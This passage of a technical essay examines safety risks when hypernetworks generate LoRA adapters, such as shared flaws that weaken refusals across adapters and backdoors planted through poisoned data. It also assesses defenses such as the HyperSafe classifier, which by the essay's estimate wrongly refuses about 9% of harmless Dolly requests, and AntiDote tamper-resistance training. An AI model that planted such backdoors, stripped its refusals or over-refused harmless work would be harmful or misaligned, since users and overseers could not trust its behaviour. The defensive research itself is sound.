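### A flaw in one hypernetwork could reach every adapter

A mistake in the insurer's fine-tuning data affects the adapter trained on that data. A mistake in a hypernetwork could affect every insurer that downloads it. This argument also depends on several claims:

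1. All adapters from one hypernetwork depend on the same weights φ.
2. A flaw in φ appears in most of those adapters, whatever the document.
3. The flaw weakens refusals.

Generated adapters depend on φ by definition, and measurements of them make it plausible that a flaw in φ would affect many of them. *Latent Merger* compared adapters for different SQuAD passages and computed how much of their combined squared size lay along a single common direction. The share was 88.8% for SHINE and 15.5% for Doc-to-LoRA, but at most 2.6% for fine-tuned adapters. Doc-to-LoRA also includes the same term, B_0A_0, in every adapter.

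A common direction may only make the model answer from an adapter instead of a prompt, which every document adapter has to do, so it isn't a flaw in itself. It is unknown whether it also weakens refusals, and a builder who trains and tests only on reading comprehension couldn't tell.

Someone could also introduce a flaw deliberately. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant hidden behaviour in LoRA adapters, which users often download and deploy after only a quick check. Those adapters were trained rather than generated. A hypernetwork could plausibly plant the same behaviour in every adapter it generates, but this is an inference from the paper's result.

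The same concentration makes part of the problem easier to test. One of Derehag's experimental settings removes every document's contribution and keeps only the shared term. The insurer could test the model in this setting with its harmful requests. If the harmful-response rate rose, the insurer would have reason to doubt every adapter from that hypernetwork; otherwise, it would only have the document-specific part left to check. If the builder then corrected φ, the insurer could regenerate all its adapters from the stored documents without collecting new data.

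### When there is no time to review each adapter

A ten-minute safety check takes about 3,000 times as long as generating an adapter with Doc-to-LoRA. The concern is that:

1. Some systems load an adapter as soon as they have generated it.
2. A useful safety check takes longer than the user will wait.
3. Adapters from the same hypernetwork differ enough in safety that testing some of them doesn't show whether the others are safe.

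*vSFT* meets the first condition because its agent gets a newly generated adapter before every attempt at a task. By contrast, an insurer with 300 new or revised policies a year would need 50 hours of staff time a year to check each adapter for ten minutes, and no customer would be waiting during the check. The argument applies much more to uploaded estimates and self-correcting agents than to documents the insurer publishes itself.

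The claim about differences between adapters matters most, and it lacks evidence. If refusals hardly vary from one adapter to another, testing a sample is enough. For example, the insurer might test 300 adapters generated from randomly chosen estimates and find that all pass. If 1% of all such adapters were unsafe, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The insurer could be fairly confident that the true share is below 1% for ordinary estimates, but the sample would not protect the insurer against an estimate written to cause harm.

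Software might take over some of the review. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), an AI agent sends test inputs to an adapter and writes a description of what the adapter does. One test used an adapter that converts commands for Docker, a tool for packaging and running software, into configuration files. The starting model got 0% of the files exactly right on its own, 26.3% with the agent's description in its prompt, and 59.5% with the adapter. The description captured much of the general behaviour but missed details. On settings for health checks, which test whether a program is still running, the model scored 8% with the description and 70% with the adapter. A reviewer who relied on such a description could miss a wrong deadline or a narrow change in refusals. The Docker adapter also came from ordinary training, so the method may work differently on generated adapters.

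### Frozen weights, easy removal and better training

Because the starting weights θ₀ never change, unloading a bad generated adapter restores all the model's inherited safety behaviour. But while the adapter is loaded, customers receive answers from θ₀ + H(c), and freezing θ₀ doesn't make those answers any safer.

Removing an adapter also depends on somebody noticing the problem. The insurer can unload an adapter in a moment, but it can't take back instructions for a fake invoice that the model has already given. In *vSFT*, the supervisor's recent feedback stays in a queue that the hypernetwork reads before each attempt, so one piece of bad feedback can influence several adapters in a row. *vSFT* also merged adapters from separate tasks into a lasting update, which gives up some of the protection of replacing each adapter with the next.

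The insurer can reduce the risk by loading an adapter only for questions about its document and sending everything else to the starting model. That would avoid most interference with unrelated questions, but it wouldn't help with a harmful request that mentions the document, such as one to alter the figures in an uploaded estimate.

A more fundamental remedy is to train the hypernetwork on unrelated questions, as Charakorn and colleagues propose. One way to do this would be to add a term to the training loss for questions x that have nothing to do with the document c:

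KL(p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_{θ+H_φ(c)}(y | x))

The term is zero when the adapter leaves the model's answers to those questions unchanged. If the builder included harmful requests among them, the hypernetwork would be trained to produce adapters that preserve the starting model's refusals. Dark Experience Replay preserved refusals during fine-tuning in a similar way, which is some reason to expect this to work. The builder would do the extra training only once, and every adapter could benefit. No published experiment has tested the idea on a document hypernetwork, and good results on familiar kinds of harmful request might not extend to unfamiliar ones.

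### HyperSafe: a generated safety classifier

Hypernetworks can also generate protection. In *HyperSafe* (2026), Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues use one to protect models that have already lost safety through fine-tuning. Their hypernetwork leaves the fine-tuned model's weights alone and generates a separate classifier for it:

1. The software runs 50 ordinary prompts from the new task through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer.
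2. The hypernetwork converts these averages into the weights of a side network, which is 3% to 4% of the model's size.
3. For each new prompt, the side network reads the model's activations and gives a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).
4. If the score is above 0.5, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers fine-tuned models on 22 datasets and trained a side network for each one, using about 7,000 harmful prompts from a collection called BeaverTails. They left out four datasets at a time, trained the hypernetwork on the other 18, and tested it on models fine-tuned on the four it had not seen. Twelve datasets served as test cases in this way. These are the averages over the 12, with harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful prompts:

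| | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B with HyperSafe | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2-7B with HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 22.4% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| AdvBench | 23.3% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 22.2% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| Task accuracy | 69.3% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

The harmful-response rate stayed below 1% for every held-out model. Training didn't use AdvBench or HEx-PHI, so the result isn't limited to BeaverTails prompts. Before fine-tuning, the two starting models gave harmful responses to between 0.2% and 4.7% of the requests. HyperSafe therefore adds a stricter filter than the models' original refusals, which fine-tuning had damaged.

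All the harmful-response rates come from a single judge, beaver-dam-7b, which belongs to the same project as the BeaverTails data, so the judge and the side networks may miss the same kinds of harm. The judge's errors matter less here than for most defences because blocked prompts always get a refusal, but they still affect the results for prompts that pass the filter. If 2% of harmful prompts passed and received harmful answers, and the judge missed half of those answers, the measured rate would be 1%. The share of harmful prompts that passed the filter would give an upper limit on the true rate without any judge, but Aliev and colleagues don't report it separately.

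The HyperSafe paper reports a harmful rate on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier with 12 billion weights, and 0.1% for HyperSafe. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how much better HyperSafe is. The fine-tuned Llama models answered only 22.4% of the prompts harmfully with no filter, and adding a filter can't raise that rate. The Llama Guard figure must therefore count prompts that the classifier failed to flag, many of which the model would have refused anyway.

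Refusal by routing lowers accuracy on some datasets, but the loss isn't visible in the average. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on sorting news articles and by 3.4 points on Dolly, the dataset closest to a claims desk's work. Because unblocked prompts go to the unchanged model, most of this loss probably comes from refusing harmless prompts. If a refusal scores zero and the blocked prompts are typical, HyperSafe refused about 9% of the harmless requests in Dolly. Aliev and colleagues did not separately test harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how thieves break into cars, where wrong refusals are most likely.

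The side network also checks only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question, which is how emergent misalignment appears. The fine-tuned model itself is as unsafe as before, and anyone who can run it without the side network gets the harmful answers. The researchers also didn't test the side network against attackers who knew about it and wrote prompts to evade it.

The protection also depends on varied training data. When Aliev and colleagues removed all the instruction-following datasets from the hypernetwork's training, the harmful-response rate on four held-out tasks rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

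It is less clear whether each model needs its own side network. A side network that the hypernetwork generated for a LoRA model worked equally well on a fully fine-tuned model for the same task. When general calibration prompts replaced prompts from the task, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the harmful-response rate rose only to 0.3%. A single side network for all versions of a starting model might do nearly as well, but the study didn't include that comparison.

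HyperSafe would be harder to use with generated document adapters. It takes up to a minute to produce a side network, far longer than Doc-to-LoRA takes to produce an adapter, and its developers tested it only on fine-tuned models. The insurer could generate one side network for the starting model and use it with every document adapter, but would have to test whether the side network still worked when the adapters changed the activations it reads.

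### AntiDote: training against harmful adapters

A developer can also use a hypernetwork before releasing a model, to make its refusals harder to remove. In *AntiDote* (2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model to resist tampering by people who have its weights. The hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that weaken the model's refusals, while the model learns to keep refusing with those adapters loaded. Training alternates between the two, so the model faces new attacks as it improves. Separate training without the harmful adapters is meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

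The researchers tested the method on ten open models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights and report that it made them more resistant to a wide range of attacks, with little loss of ability. A model that resists the tested attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, especially when an attacker can keep training it for as long as they like.

AntiDote relies on a hypernetwork that can be trained to generate adapters that weaken refusals. It does not provide the missing measurement of whether a hypernetwork trained only to recall documents also weakens refusals by accident. A model trained with AntiDote might resist such accidental damage too, but a document adapter could change the model in ways that training didn't cover.
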